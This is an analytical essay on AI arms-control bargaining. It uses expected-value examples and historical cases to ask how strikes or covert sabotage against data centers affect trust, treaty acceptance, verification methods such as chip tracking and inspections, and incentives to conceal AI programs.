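Suppose a government would gain 10 from an AI treaty if its partner complied and lose 15 if the partner cheated. Before a strike, it puts the chance of compliance at 0.7. Its expected gain is 7 and its expected loss 4.5, so the treaty is worth 2.5 to it. The partner then bombs one of its data centers, and the government lowers its estimate to 0.5. The expected gain is now 5 and the expected loss 7.5, so it refuses a treaty it would have signed a month earlier.

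Verification can make the deal acceptable again. If inspections reveal cheating early enough to cut the loss from 15 to 8, the government needs a trust level of only 8 ÷ 18, or about 0.44. Its trust of 0.5 is sufficient, and the treaty has an expected value of 1. But inspections might also reveal targets for the attacker's next strike. If the government counts that exposure as a loss of 2, whether or not the partner cheats, the trust it needs rises to 10 ÷ 18, or about 0.56, and it refuses again.

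| Situation | Trust needed | Target's trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 0.60 | 0.7 | Signs |
| After the strike | 0.60 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| After the strike, with verification | 0.44 | 0.5 | Signs |
| After the strike, with verification that exposes its sites | 0.56 | 0.5 | Refuses |

So far the example assumes that a government can refuse without consequences. Supporters of deterrence would object that, after the strike, refusing could mean another attack. If that gives refusal an expected loss of 5, even an unverified treaty worth −2.5 is the better choice, and the government would sign with trust as low as 0.40. A strike can therefore lower the target's trust and still lead it to sign.

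There is some historical support for this. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a 2025 book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly writes that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 made Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, more willing to explore giving up his secret weapons programs. But Libya had not just been attacked, so this is better evidence that a believable threat helps negotiations than that bombing the other side does.

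For the threat to work, signing must also make the target safer. If the government expects the same loss of 5 whether it signs or refuses, that loss doesn't affect its choice, and it again needs trust of 0.60 to sign. With its trust at 0.5, it should sign only if signing cuts the expected loss from further attacks by more than half.

### Persuading the target that compliance will protect it

Thomas Schelling explained, in a passage that Cebul and colleagues quote, that "One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't." A state that has bombed a data center can easily make the threat believable. To make the assurance believable too, it must persuade the target that it would have held back if the target had behaved differently, and that it will hold back in future.

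Pauly's chapter describes three ways even a sincere attacker can fail to give this assurance, and all three could arise over AI.

An attacker may make several demands under the same threat. If Washington threatened China's data centers over both superintelligence and Taiwan, Beijing could expect an attack even if it gave way on AI. According to Pauly, South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. An attacker that wants an AI treaty would do better to tie the threat to one demand and drop the threat once the target complies.

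An ally or a rival faction may also carry out attacks that the original attacker has promised to stop. This danger is unusually large in AI because several governments could have both the motive and the ability to sabotage a leading project. An American promise would not protect a Chinese laboratory from Russian hackers, and China might not be able to tell which country the hackers worked for.

Finally, the target may fear that what its concessions reveal will lead to further demands. Inspectors who come to check one training run might discover a better algorithm or a military project. Britain and the United States eased this fear in Libya by privately showing how much they already knew, so Qaddafi had less to lose by admitting the rest. An attacker with good intelligence on a rival's AI program could do the same, though it might have to reveal how it got the information.

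AI adds its own difficulty because the dangerous level of capability may change after the treaty is signed. A model that seems harmless at signing might become dangerous once someone finds a better way to use it. The attacker would then want tighter limits, and the target would face a new demand after it had already complied. In the account of 1941 that Pauly's chapter follows, the United States similarly answered Japanese concessions with additional conditions, until leaders in Tokyo concluded that the oil embargo would never end. A treaty could reduce this risk by setting out in advance how the parties will revise the limits and what they may not do in the meantime.

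A state with a damaged reputation can still give credible assurances. Qaddafi gave up his weapons programs in 2003, and eight years later the United States took part in the military campaign against him. Iran still accepted nuclear limits in 2015, after the Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its demands over missiles and foreign policy. Pauly concludes that a reputation for breaking such bargains makes assurance harder, but that other measures can overcome it. He reached that conclusion before Iran was attacked during negotiations. Since those attacks, Iran has repeatedly asked for protection against further strikes.

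The target's strength can also make the attacker's promise more believable. China and the United States can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which gives each a reason to keep a promise not to bomb the other's data centers. Open bombing is therefore more likely against a weaker country that cannot retaliate this way.

### Secret sabotage and doubtful blame

Between China and the United States, secret sabotage is more plausible than bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. A developer whose new model performs badly may never know whether a foreign agency caused it.

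An attack reduces trust in a suspected state less when it is unclear who was responsible. Suppose that, in the earlier bargain, the government's trust would be 0.5 if it knew its partner had attacked and 0.7 if it knew its partner was innocent. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its trust is 0.6, exactly what the unverified treaty requires. It should therefore sign only if it thinks its partner is probably innocent.

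Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that red lines and responsibility are less clear in AI sabotage than in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme does not require identifying the attacker, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. That is reasonable for deterrence, but an assurance does require a known attacker. A government cannot convincingly promise to stop something it denies doing, and the target cannot check whether the promise has been kept if it can't tell sabotage from bad luck.

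Because of this ambiguity, a state could also lose its rival's trust without having attacked anyone. If it has announced that it is ready to sabotage dangerous projects, the rival may blame it for every failed training run and faulty batch of chips.

Third states are likely to miss secret sabotage, so it would do little damage to the attacker's credibility with them unless someone exposed it. But if the target learned halfway through negotiations that the attacker had been corrupting its models since before the first meeting, it would have the same complaint that Iran made about the strikes of June 2025. After an open bombing, both sides would at least start talks knowing what had happened.

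### Enforcement that both sides have accepted

An attack before any treaty exists breaks the UN Charter and shows what the attacker will do when it is afraid. If the two sides had agreed on a response to cheating, and one state carried it out after inspectors confirmed a violation, observers would have less reason to think that state breaks its promises. They might trust it more, because it responded as the treaty said it would and did not act before the violation.

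Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which several states could use together to disable a project. Switching off chips under an agreed procedure would not involve force, so it would avoid the legal problem. A treaty clause allowing one party to bomb another would be much more doubtful. States cannot set aside the ban on force by agreement, and lawyers disagree about how far a government can consent in advance to foreign military action on its territory. Security Council authorization would settle the legal question, but China, Russia and the United States could each veto it.

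Even when the parties have agreed on how to respond to a violation, someone must decide whether one has occurred. If each party can decide for itself, a frightened government may call an ambiguous training run a violation and strike, and the target will see the strike as an ordinary attack with a legal excuse. If both must agree, the violator can block the decision. An outside panel might avoid both problems if it had access to the evidence and the parties had accepted its authority before they knew whom it would accuse.

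The order of events also affects whether the treaty is valid. If an unlawful strike forced the target to sign, Article 52 of the Vienna Convention might void the treaty, including its enforcement clause. Parties avoid this problem if they negotiate the clause before anyone has attacked.

### What inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, most of which rely on the fact that leading developers use large numbers of specialized chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit outlined a three-part system. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that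 nobody could secretly collect enough unmonitored ones for a large training run.

Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and divided them by how much help they need from the state under suspicion. Some, such as satellite images or monitoring of energy use, need little or none. Others, such as inspections of data centers, need its permission. A third group depends on rules about the chips, such as requiring them to report their location.

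In another chapter of the collection that includes Mueller's, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe doubt that such methods can support arms control on AI. Civilian and military AI look almost identical and are part of many other systems. Inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections posed a smaller problem because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed.

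One proposal is for leading states and companies to agree on ways to keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or technical markers. This would make it easier to see what a rival was deploying. It would help less with superintelligence, because a civilian company could build the system that other governments feared.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a different answer to the problem of secrecy, in which AI inspectors examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is complying. They called the idea speculative in 2025, and both sides would still have to trust the inspection software. Hendrycks and Khoja described later work on verification as "early yet promising".

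The chip-based proposals are more convincing for a limit on very large training runs than for a limit on what AI systems can do. Large runs need many chips and a lot of power, which are hard to conceal entirely. But developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computation, so a limit on computation could permit more capable models every year. Inspectors would also have trouble detecting a stolen or copied model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

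In the bargain above, partial verification of this kind might cut the loss caused by cheating from 15 to 12, which would lower the required trust only to 12 ÷ 22, or about 0.55. That would help two governments that had never attacked each other, but it would not be enough for a target whose trust had fallen to 0.5.

### Why a struck state might hide its program

A strike also gives the target reasons to make verification harder. Chips that report their location would assure a rival that nobody was using them for a forbidden project, but they would also show the rival where to strike. A country that had just lost a data center would probably want to turn off the location reporting. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites suggests that such a country might refuse human inspectors too.

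Mueller's chapter lists the standard ways to survive an attack: concealment, deception, stronger buildings and spare capacity, including capacity in allied countries. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure to discourage a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to discourage attacks by making the country's AI industry more resilient. These measures might make a first strike less likely. But if one happens anyway, or if both sides later want limits, a dispersed program is harder to count.

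Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It would also be difficult to cool, and spies or hackers could still reach it. They want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers in this way, because each side's vulnerability reassures the other. A state that has already suffered an attack has little reason to accept that argument.

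After a strike, the target could spread its AI work across many smaller sites, mix it with commercial computing or rent capacity abroad. It might lose some efficiency, but it would no longer depend on a few buildings that a rival could photograph by satellite. Iraq made a similar move after the Osirak raid, and AI software is easier to relocate than enrichment equipment because a developer can copy a model to another site before an attack.

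Concealment also changes the attacker's calculation. Suppose the attacker has the same 10 to gain from the treaty and 15 to lose, but before the strike it could monitor the target's large data centers well enough to cut its possible loss to 8. It then needed trust of only 0.44 to sign. Once the target has dispersed its program, the possible loss returns to 15 and the attacker needs trust of 0.60. The strike therefore raises the trust the attacker needs before it will sign, in addition to lowering the target's trust in the attacker's promises.

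The target would then want protection from attack before it revealed its sites, while the attacker would want to see the sites before it gave up the option of attacking them. Mueller's chapter notes that a state cannot maximize both protection, which deters attack, and vulnerability, which reassures a rival. The two states might exchange small amounts of each. For example, the target could open one data center to inspectors from a third country if the attacker verifiably withdrew the missiles that threatened it. A cyberweapon cannot be withdrawn in the same way, because its owner can keep a copy.
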